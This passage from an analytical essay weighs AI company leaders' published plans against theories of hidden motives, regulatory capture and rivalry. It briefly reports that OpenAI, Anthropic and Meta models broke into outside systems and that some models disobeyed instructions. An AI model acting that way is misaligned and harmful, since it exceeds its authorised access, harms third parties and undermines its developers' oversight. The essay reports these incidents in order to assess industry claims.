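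As a substitute, Hassabis proposed an American standards body in July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of its funding, and the government would oversee it. Companies would at first share their most capable models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its maker could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation were serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running within months (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

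Zuckerberg's plan is the newest and the least focused on catastrophe. *Personal Superintelligence*, his July 2025 letter for Meta, set the goal of giving everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them with their own aims. Meta would draw on its money, data centres, billions of users, and devices such as glasses that see what the wearer sees. He contrasted this with others in the industry, who he said want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a dole. He mentioned new safety concerns and said that Meta would be careful about what it released openly, but he gave no fallback plan.

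Zuckerberg filled some gaps in a longer letter in August 2026, arguing that superintelligence should be spread widely so that no institution could dominate. Meta resumed releasing some models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model on their own machines. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also gave Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. That is a check on the company, but he still hasn't said what Meta would do if spreading superintelligence turned out to be dangerous.

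### Amodei and Leo Szilard

Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and his hero in it is the physicist Leo Szilard, according to VandeHei's digest of Roose's book. When Bloomberg interviewed him in June 2026, Amodei identified with Szilard rather than Oppenheimer, the more obvious comparison, according to the summary published with the transcript of *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026).

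Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. As the prospect of a weapon grew, he urged other physicists to keep their results secret, but this failed when a team in Paris published in 1939. Fearing that Germany would build a bomb, he then drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that alerted President Roosevelt, and he worked on the American project. In 1945, after Germany's defeat, he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms.

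Szilard could foresee a weapon, push for it and then try to restrain it without contradicting himself, because he feared throughout what would happen if the wrong people had it. Amodei claims the same consistency. If the comparison is right, he builds AI mainly out of fear, rather than for the technical sweetness that Oppenheimer described. Anthropic also began with a mild version of Szilard's secrecy. It generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, and it held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, in 2022.

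But Szilard's example is not very encouraging. Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the race he feared was mostly one-sided. He also lost his influence once the weapon existed. The Army controlled it, and his petition did not reach President Truman before Hiroshima. Amodei might answer that he has avoided that mistake by keeping control of the company that builds the technology. That control gives him more say than Szilard had, but it also means he could lose a fortune and a position by stopping, which was not true of Szilard.

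### The argument the plans share

Despite their differences, the plans depend on much the same argument:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not we build it.
2. It matters who builds it.
3. We would build it more safely than the others, or share it more fairly.
4. Taking part gives us influence that we would not have from outside.
5. So we should build it.

Anthropic calls its plan a "calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, reposted that passage to mock it and replied that the real danger is rich and powerful people keeping the technology to themselves. He also thinks it matters who builds AI, but he doesn't trust Anthropic to do it.

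Some leaders say that advanced AI is coming anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain: Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reported that Amodei described the transition in January 2026 as "both turbulent and inevitable". Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg wrote in July that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". If a single American company closed, the others would carry on. The evidence for this view grew that summer, when Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, reached the level of the best American ones.

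That was much less true when the companies began. In 2010 Hassabis could hardly get investors to understand what he was proposing. And "anyway" usually means "even if we alone stop", which doesn't show that everyone together could not stop. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, makes this point about countries, arguing that if the technology is as dangerous as its makers claim, competition between great powers is reckless and only international cooperation will do. Altman also ran two claims together in his 2023 essay when he wrote that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Someone who thinks stopping is undesirable has little reason to look hard for ways to make it possible.

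Few people would dispute that it matters who builds advanced AI, since a careless developer is worse than a careful one. But every company says it would be the better developer. Zuckerberg wrote that if the other laboratories lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. They can't both be right about which company is safest, because each sees something close to the other's remedy as the danger. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had treated safety as a question of who holds power and ignored whether anyone can control the systems.

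Recent accidents don't help any of the companies claim to be the most careful. By early August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg's letter appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. One company may still be more careful than another, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

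The premise that taking part gives influence has fairly good support. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The race to the top was not the only cause, because the British government had also asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain: AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella publicly praised Hassabis's standards body, and that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". A professor with the same idea would probably have received less attention.

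But only companies at the frontier have this influence, so a company that wants to keep it has to keep training better models. Because the next model is always needed to keep the influence, the company can always put off using that influence to stop.

### Whether joining the race speeds it up

The conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true, because the argument leaves out a risk. A new competitor brings money and talent into the field and frightens the other companies. If that brings powerful AI closer, everyone has less time to make it safe.

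Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company develops advanced AI first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has a one in four chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17.5%. But if its arrival also hurries everyone, so that both risks rise by three points, the total is 20.5%, which is worse than if it had stayed out. If they rise by only two points, the total is 19.5%, and joining still lowers the risk. The case for joining depends on how much safer the newcomer is and how much its arrival hurries everyone, and nobody has measured either.

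History suggests that the second quantity is not small. In 2019, some of Anthropic's founders worked out how predictably models improve with more computing power and data. According to Anthropic, the same team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. They believed that rapid progress was coming, and they helped bring it about.

The clearest case is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released before Google had released its own chatbot. Hassabis responded, "This is war", according to Fortune (2026). Google has since reoriented itself around the boom that ChatGPT started, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. DeepMind, which for years had faced no pressure to contribute to profits, became central to Google's main products. In The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), Hassabis says his laboratory sped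 up by merging with another Google team and working more like a start-up. Google already had the researchers and the chips, but OpenAI gave it a reason to move faster.

Altman's reply, which he also gave the Senate, is that releasing weak systems early gives society time to adapt. He wrote in 2023 that a slower final stretch would be easier to make safe, and that developers might need to coordinate to slow down. This is a reasonable argument for gradual release, but it doesn't show that the years gained in public experience outweigh the years lost because Google and others sped up. Altman hasn't tried to estimate either.

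Anthropic admits the problem more directly. It wrote that its safety research must not speed up dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. Its best evidence of good faith is that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

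That decision also supports the claim that AI was coming anyway. ChatGPT started the boom in November 2022 without Anthropic, whose restraint had delayed it by perhaps half a year. Anthropic's own models have since reached the frontier, and a company that leads the field can't easily claim that it is only keeping pace. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that they would never push the frontier forward.

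The argument also goes wrong when several companies use it at once. Each can truthfully say that the others would continue without it, but each is also part of the reason the others give. Hassabis's answer at Davos resolves this without contradicting the argument. A leader who means the argument should keep building if he would be the only one to stop, and agree to stop if everyone does. His attitude to joint limits is therefore better evidence of whether he means it than his refusal to stop alone.

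### Are these texts plans?

In 2022 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that had long warned of human extinction from AI, challenged the companies to publish their plans. Rob Bensinger wrote the challenge on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, and Nate Soares. They praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment, the problem of making AI do what its makers intend. They disagreed with OpenAI's plan to use somewhat unreliable AI to help fix more powerful AI, but thought it very important that the company had a plan and had announced it. They asked Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one.

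MIRI's researchers thought that writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and notice when new evidence overturns an assumption. They didn't expect any plan to work out as written, and they were willing to let companies keep sensitive details vague. But they wanted something more definite than building AGI and trusting conscientious people to sort out the safety afterwards.

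One commenter replied that he would be very surprised if the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if they had no agreed document. Others complained that Bensinger had not shown the companies a draft, and he offered to publicise any reply that proved MIRI wrong. So Yudkowsky's impression was a well-informed outsider's guess.

Altman's essay and Anthropic's both appeared within a few months of MIRI's challenge. Anthropic said it published then because public awareness of AI was growing, so the challenge may not have influenced the timing. But *Core views on AI safety* meets most of the standard MIRI set. In it, the company stated its assumptions, admitted that they might be wrong, and said what it would do in three different scenarios.

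A plan, as defined earlier, needs a goal, ordered steps and a fallback, and each leader lacks at least one of these or has only a weak version of it. Hassabis had the clearest steps in 2010 but no fallback. OpenAI's Charter had an excellent fallback with a numerical trigger, but it gave only a general direction instead of steps. Altman told Thompson in 2025 that the company had no real plan in its early days, and in 2023 he wrote that poor expert forecasts made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". Zuckerberg has a goal and the means to pursue it.

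Anthropic comes closest to having all three, though it plays this down. It wrote that it tends to believe "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and that it treats its next research steps as short-term bets. That is a sensible attitude to research. Its fallback plan has a more serious gap. Anthropic promised to sound the alarm if safety proved impossible, but it didn't say which results would convince it, and it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. Without a test agreed beforehand, a company with a great deal to lose will have to decide under pressure whether to sound the alarm.

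The statements of summer 2026 are more detailed, but much of the detail is about what governments should do. Hassabis designed a regulator and Amodei asked for compulsory tests. Altman, according to Axios, wanted the state to have the tools to slow AI development and to decide whether to use them. Leaving that decision to governments may well be right, but it means that no company can carry out the step on which safety most depends.

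The leaders have real strategies, which consist of a direction, some working rules and a few conditional promises. Only parts of these strategies are definite enough for an outsider to tell when a company has failed to follow them.

### Reasons or rationalisations

The main objection to this view is that the leaders already wanted to build AI and found their reasons afterwards. Hassabis came close to saying this at Stanford, where he called AI the most fascinating and important thing to spend a life on and said that if DeepMind had failed, he would have found some way to do it "in academia or wherever".

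Each man's theory of what is dangerous also favours his company. Zuckerberg has billions of individual users and fears powerful institutions. Amodei sells access to closed models and worries about open ones from China. Altman has bought enormous amounts of computing power while his revenue was comparatively small, and he explains the purchases by a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes his principles as also serving to justify OpenAI's business decisions. In the blog post *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Jeremy Daly argues that Zuckerberg uses confident talk of inevitability to get shareholders to tolerate enormous bets. Daly also argues that Zuckerberg presents a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, because governments could regulate instead. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions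 advertising once* found that the 6,542-word letter omits advertising, the source of nearly all Meta's revenue.

Amodei's beliefs fit Anthropic's business, but an outsider can't tell from the fit alone which came first. He told Bloomberg that Anthropic chose to sell to businesses because consumer apps encourage addiction, and that a company whose business model conflicts with its values will end up betraying those values or becoming irrelevant. If his account is true, he picked the business to suit his beliefs rather than the reverse.

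Hassabis's admission weakens this view less than it seems to, because a person can love a subject and also have a plan for it. His remark explains why he works on AI but not why he demanded an ethics board from Google. An argument that suits the person making it can also still be true. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its forecast of rapid progress might reflect a bias from working on AI, but asked readers to consider the forecast plausible enough to prepare for.

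One sign that a stated reason is not a rationalisation is that it includes a condition under which its author would have to stop, which someone who only wants permission to continue will avoid naming. OpenAI's original Charter included a clear one, since it named a rival's likely success as grounds for giving up the race. The April 2026 principles are weaker because Altman decides when the period for collaboration has arrived. Anthropic named a condition but no way of measuring it, and Zuckerberg named no condition. The objection that these plans are rationalisations is therefore strongest against Zuckerberg and weakest against the OpenAI of 2018.

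### What the view predicts

If the leaders follow the plans they have published, they should give the same reasons in private as in public, including to people they have no need to impress. Changes of plan should follow new evidence about the technology, and the leaders should announce and explain them at the time. A run of unannounced changes that all made building easier would count heavily against this view.

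The companies should also behave differently from one another, because their plans differ. Anthropic should hold a model back when its tests look bad, even if a rival is about to release something similar. OpenAI should release early and in small steps. Meta should keep releasing its model weights after it has caught up, even when secrecy would be more profitable. Hassabis should keep putting people and chips into science, even when the same resources would improve a chatbot. If they all respond to each other's launches in the same way, their plans explain little of their behavior.

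The main premise is that powerful AI is coming anyway, and the best test would come if that stopped being true. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a pause and could check that every laboratory was keeping to it. A leader who had built AI only because it was coming anyway should be relieved and stop. He should also have worked for such an agreement beforehand and accepted terms that bound his own company as tightly as the rest.

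## The view that they follow a hidden plan

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Anyone who believed the companies' published plans could see this as the leaders keeping their word. Others noticed that the companies offering to compete less hard were in the lead, and that some of them were preparing to go public.

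People who suspect a hidden plan disagree about its purpose. Some think the leaders talk about catastrophe to advertise their products. Others think the leaders want to distract from the harm AI already does, or to obtain laws that keep out competitors. A darker suspicion is that they want AGI for the personal power it would give them. These suspicions aren't all consistent with each other. For example, the leaders could advertise just by talking, but they would need legislation to keep out competitors.

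### Warnings as advertising

After Amodei's September essay, Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, suggested that talk of dangerous AI is useful "hype & puffery" for companies preparing to go public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the charge that such talk is advertising, but he fairly states its logic, which is that AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help run your business. Investors also can't test a claim about models that don't exist yet, and a frightening forecast sounds less like salesmanship than a cheerful one does.

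If warnings sold AI well, the people who profit most from AI should give them most often. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in a late 2024 essay for Obsolete, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Of those leading such companies at the time, only Musk had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years since ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

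Lovely also cites an account in Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* of a 2014 meeting to which Zuckerberg invited Musk. Zuckerberg evidently thought that talk of extinction was bad for business, and he wanted Musk to tone down his warnings so that lawmakers wouldn't think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

But these companies sell different things. Huang supplies chips to every laboratory, so he does not need anyone to believe that one company's model is uniquely powerful. A commenter on the essay suggested that executives' views of the danger might reflect their market strategies, which would explain why they disagree.

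The leaders' changes of tone are better evidence, because they let us compare what each man said at different times. Altman warned of extinction in 2015, but in November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" left the subject out. In October 2024 Amodei published 14,000 words on the benefits of AI, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". Both men sounded more cheerful as their companies grew, the opposite of what the advertising version predicts.

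Since then the pattern has reversed. The warnings grew louder in 2026 as the companies prepared their share offerings, as we would expect if Burry's charge were true. But the companies' models had also broken into outside systems that summer, which would have alarmed a sincere leader too. The timing is therefore weak evidence for either side.

### Warnings as a distraction

In another version of this view, the leaders talk about extinction so that people pay less attention to what AI does now, such as copying writers' work or using scarce water. According to Lovely, critics on the left popularised the idea of an industry conspiracy, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later advanced variants of it. The best argument for this version is that newspapers and legislatures have limited time, so attention to extinction can leave less for current harms. Writers can already sue a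 company for copying their work, but nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened, so a company facing such lawsuits might well prefer hearings about the distant future.

It isn't clear that warnings have this effect. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the downside of AI was that humanity might at some point lose control of it. The presenter's voice-over explained this as a problem of disinformation and fake images, so the broadcast shifted attention from a distant harm to a present one.

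The fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 supports the distraction version better. Lovely calls the bill the first real attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on AI. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI had warned of catastrophe and then fought a law meant to prevent one, as if it wanted people to discuss the danger but didn't want binding rules. But an ordinary dislike of regulation explains OpenAI's opposition equally well, and Lovely does not list Anthropic among the bill's opponents.

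### How regulatory capture would work

Critics in 2026 mostly accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture. The Chicago economist George Stigler proposed the theory in 1971, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2021). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and operate it for their own benefit. Fair Observer's *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets* explains that a producer knows what a licensing rule is worth to him and can afford a lobbyist, while each consumer loses too little to notice. The Townhall column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

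In AI, the process would begin with a leading company warning of danger and asking for safety rules. In his essay, Amodei asked Congress to require transparency and outside audits. Audits cost a large company about as much as a small one. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, and a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half. The Townhall columnist points out that product liability works differently, since what a company owes in court grows with the damage its products do, and complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention it.

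The cost then keeps competitors out. A start-up that can't pay for audits has to stay small or sell itself to a bigger company. Firms that release open models may not be able to comply, because they can't recall a model that people have downloaded. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, adds that such rules could also hold off Chinese companies. It says that if everyone slowed down together, the leaders would also save on training new models while still earning money from the ones already on sale.

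How much competition the rules would exclude depends on which companies they cover. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as wanting regulation that "targets all US frontier AI companies", which would leave most start-ups alone. The rules would most threaten the companies just behind the leaders. The Townhall columnist thinks Meta is the most exposed, because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

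Finally, the leading companies help write and enforce the rules. Lawmakers who know little about AI ask the companies for advice, so incumbents often end up writing their own regulation, a point that R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* credits to the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Wei, Ezell and colleagues consider industry's participation in policymaking important but warn in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that it can lead to regulatory capture.

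The companies may also choose the inspectors. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, as the kind of group to have desks inside the laboratories. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

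Commentators on both the left and the right distrust the companies on this point. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. The conservative columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was the wrong word because big business had created the rules in the first place.

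None of this requires a hidden plan. Economists tell a story in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them because they could sell more. Analysts at the R Street Institute compare worries about AI safety to the Baptists' convictions, because those worries give incumbents a moral justification for seeking profit. Amodei could have both motives, and even The American Conservative grants that he may have some benevolent intentions. If a rule would enrich Anthropic, that is a reason to examine the rule closely, but it doesn't show that he proposed it for the money.

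### David Sacks's charge

David Sacks was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On 13 September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, saying their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He also questioned their motives, telling them to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces.

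Sacks pointed out that the companies could owe enormous damages if one of their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and that customers already avoid unpredictable models. He argued that after the break-in at Hugging Face, trading some power for reliability was simply good business. He said the two companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down without demanding their preferred rules in return. Otherwise, he would conclude that they had been seeking regulatory capture or staging an "election-season psyop".

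SBS reported the remark without the word "purely", making it a denial that altruism plays any part. Sacks's original claim is milder and almost certainly true, since people in business rarely have only one motive.

But the test he proposes can't distinguish a sincere leader from a selfish one. If caution is good business, a selfish company would slow down too, and a sincere leader might refuse to slow down alone for fear that a less careful rival would overtake him. Sacks replies that Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies at the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But antitrust law may forbid competitors to make that kind of agreement, and Sacks also tells them to stop asking for relief from that law. The Townhall columnist, who shares his suspicions, concedes that without that relief, rivals who discussed how fast each would move would have a problem under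 the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law.

### Whether the companies behave as the capture theory predicts

The economist Alex Tabarrok, in a September post, *What Regulatory Capture Actually Looks Like*, argued that the standard model of capture does not apply to these calls for a slowdown. His co-blogger Cowen (2026) agreed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. He said that compute is what to watch, since it costs real money, and that investment in it was continuing and even intensifying. This counts against the idea that the leaders want a slowdown to save on training. It also casts some doubt on how much they want a slowdown at all, although they also need chips to serve customers and may have signed the contracts long before.

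*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) examines how AI companies and governments bend regulation to the industry's advantage. The most common arguments it found in defence of this were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. None of these is a warning of catastrophe. AI companies that want favourable treatment seem to usually ask for weaker rules, as they did in California.

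The charge of seeking regulatory capture fits Altman best. In May 2023 he proposed that Congress create an agency to license large AI models and test them before release. A writer for Econlib, a free-market economics site, saw the licences as barriers to entry. The newsletter Hardcore Software said everyone should ask why the leader of a new industry was "pleading to be regulated". A year later OpenAI opposed the California bill. A company seeking capture would support rules it expects to shape and resist rules others have written. A sincere supporter of regulation would need good reasons to oppose the bill, and Lovely thinks few of the opponents' arguments survive scrutiny.

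### Alexander's reply

Alexander calls the advertising, distraction and capture stories clearly false. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. According to Alexander, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

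So many academics probably wouldn't share the worry if a few companies had invented it for profit. But people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer survey questions about it, and a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance still expects humanity to survive. Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe also range from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, according to SBS. Even if the academics are right, an executive could repeat their warning for selfish reasons.

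Alexander also points to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This overstates Hinton's independence, although Hinton did give up his job at Google. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Some former employees risked or gave up money to warn people. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions.

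The Townhall columnist doubts that Coxon is independent. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for at most four months and had once held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor. The first three accounts to spread his message belonged to people who run groups funded through another investor, Jaan Tallinn. These ties weaken Alexander's claim that the worried people outside the companies are independent of those companies. But rich people who feared AI might well fund campaigners and also invest in the company they considered most careful, so the ties are about as likely if their fear is real as if it is faked. The columnist's argument also doesn't apply to the academics in the survey.

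### Warnings from before the companies existed

On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and others, in a conversation whose published record runs to 62 pages. As Alexander points out, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. Since he took part in such a long discussion with nothing to sell, he was probably interested in the danger of AI for its own sake.

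Amodei's statements from 2017 bear more directly on his proposals today. He was then working on safety at OpenAI, and he told a podcast by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he hoped to get AI developers to cooperate as their number grew. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who outlined a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. So in 2017, when he had an employer to protect but not a company of his own, Amodei was already looking for an agreement among competitors. He called for one as the head of Anthropic nine years later.

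Altman's warnings began closer to the founding of his company. In February 2015 he wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He was co-founding OpenAI by June, so he may already have been thinking about entering the field in February. In June he also predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. Musk had warned about AI for years before he started xAI, though he had co-founded OpenAI in between.

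So Amodei, at least, can't have invented the danger to promote a company he founded seven years later. But his sincerity in 2013 doesn't settle why he favours a particular law in 2026. A doctor who campaigned against smoking for years might start a company that sells nicotine patches. If she then asked the government to require expensive tests of every new patch, she would surely still be sincere about smoking, but people should wonder whether she was also thinking of her competitors, and she may not know the answer herself.

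People who talk to the leaders privately tend to believe them. An AI company employee told Lovely that they had discussed the matter with "basically everyone relevant" and that the concern was usually genuine. This is an anonymous remark from an insider, so it deserves little more weight than Harris's story about executives who want to meet a superior intelligence.

Events after Amodei's essay give some support to Alexander's claim that the plots would be foolish. According to SBS, Trump spoke of a disgusting conspiracy against AI that would please only China. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. CNBC reported that Anthropic's share-offering documents would list a backlash against AI as a risk to investors. A company that frightens the public may not get the mild regulation it wants. But intelligent people sometimes adopt bad plans, and the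 backlash was harder to foresee in 2023, when Altman asked for licences.

### A plan to gain lasting personal power

Alexander's arguments don't weaken the suspicion that a leader wants AGI for the power it would give him, because someone with that aim would believe the warnings. A man who concluded in 2013 that AI might one day overpower humanity could easily have concluded as well that whoever controlled such a system would have more power than anyone in history. That thought might frighten him, tempt him, or both. His early warnings would then be sincere, and the independent experts who take the danger seriously would only support his belief that AGI could bring such power. His plan wouldn't be foolish either, because if AGI gave him what he hoped for, it would be worth years of losses and bad publicity.

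This version also fits Zuckerberg, whom the others hardly fit. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, so he can't have been using that fear to sell anything. But he controls Meta's shareholder votes, and he wants billions of people to rely on a personal AI from Meta.

Cowen comes closest to making this case, though he doesn't believe in a sinister plot. He concluded from Roose's book on the AI race that Amodei, Altman and Musk each distrust the others with very powerful AI and sincerely believe their own company should win. He thinks they are selfish about power rather than money, by which he means an immense ability to achieve their ends before the others do. He doesn't assume they want to coerce anyone, and he regards their behaviour as ordinary competition with unusually high stakes.

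To prove that this ambition amounts to a hidden plan, a critic would have to show that at least one leader intends to keep control permanently and is concealing the steps. Public statements can't show this, because leaders would deny having such a plan whether or not they had one. The messages OpenAI's founders wrote to one another about who would control AGI are much better evidence.

### What each version predicts

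If the warnings are advertising, leaders would time them to suit fund-raising and keep them general. They would avoid specific admissions that their own models disobeyed instructions, because these put customers off. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose such failures in 2026, which counts against the advertising explanation unless outsiders would have exposed the failures anyway. If the warnings are meant to distract from present harms, leaders would talk most about extinction when courts and journalists were busy with those harms, and would change the subject when asked about copying or fake images.

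The capture version is easiest to test in the details of legislation. Congress could propose a law that pays for small companies' audits, lets the government choose the inspectors and leaves product liability in place. A leader who wants safety should accept it, perhaps with objections to the cost, while one who wants protection from competitors would lose interest because the law would no longer provide it.

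Leaders seeking lasting power would likely give up money to keep control. They would hold on to their votes when selling shares and resist any outside body that could overrule them, even one that would hurt their rivals more than them. As AGI came close, they would keep their best systems for themselves instead of selling them. Leaders who sincerely distrusted their rivals might do all of this too, but they would likely be willing to hand over control to a government or competitor they had good reason to trust.

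## The view that rivalry and competition drive them

On this view, distrust has drawn the leaders of frontier AI companies into a race that none of them wants. In this account, Amodei, Altman and Musk each try to build very powerful AI first because they think the others would be dangerous with it. Proponents also argue that even a leader who doesn't care about winning has to keep up, because rivals would overtake a company that slowed down, and its investors or board might replace its leader.

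### Cowen's argument

The economist Cowen took this picture of mutual distrust from Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles*, a history of the race to build AGI. Cowen thinks people should believe these leaders when they say they want AI to benefit humanity. If a leader is sure that his own company winning would be best for the world, ambition and conscience both give him a reason to win.

Rivalry would explain how Amodei could call for a slower pace and release a new model within days. Cowen accepts that the leaders worry about safety, but he thinks they worry even more about someone else winning. If we treat them as authorities on AI, he says, the lesson is that "who gets it is the most important thing of all".

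He would like all the companies, including Meta and Google, to roughly tie for first place, which would keep any one of them from dominating. But slowing down is hardest in a close race, since even a short delay can make a company lose its place.

Cowen concludes too quickly that leaders who distrust their rivals are sincere. Amodei may really distrust Altman and still have fooled himself about how much better he would do. Anyone who badly wants to win will find it easy to believe that his opponent would be a disaster. The continuing investment in compute does not favour Cowen's theory over the others either, since a leader who loves building or secretly wants power would also buy all the chips he could.

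### Roose's portraits

VandeHei's digest of Roose's book and interviews describes Amodei as a "survivalist" who thinks he must build the bomb before reckless people do. VandeHei can't tell whether the reckless people are the Chinese or Altman. In an interview for CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, Roose called Amodei's argument "genuine and sincere" and not a marketing stunt. Reporting by The Information supports Roose. Amodei wrote early OpenAI memos on computers with no internet connection, to keep hackers out, and he worried that someone would kidnap him in China. OpenAI had no customers at the time, so he can hardly have taken such precautions to impress them.

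Altman is the "seller", who can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. He has unshakable faith in scaling, the idea that AI keeps improving as developers make models bigger and train them with more compute. Many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things. VandeHei concludes that Altman would sacrifice almost anything to be the biggest and fastest, but can't tell what his purpose is. This portrait therefore explains why other people distrust Altman better than it explains why he builds AI.

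Hassabis is the "scientist", who doubted that scaling would work and never wanted a race, but he likes to win. People who know him call him ferociously competitive, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He dared colleagues to beat him at table football, and when he finally lost, he stood up and said his soul was on fire. Asked what it would take to win at AI, he said that winning means helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely. Cowen doesn't name Hassabis, but this answer is close to Cowen's argument because it equates winning with the public good. Taken literally, though, it would let Hassabis count another company's success as a win.

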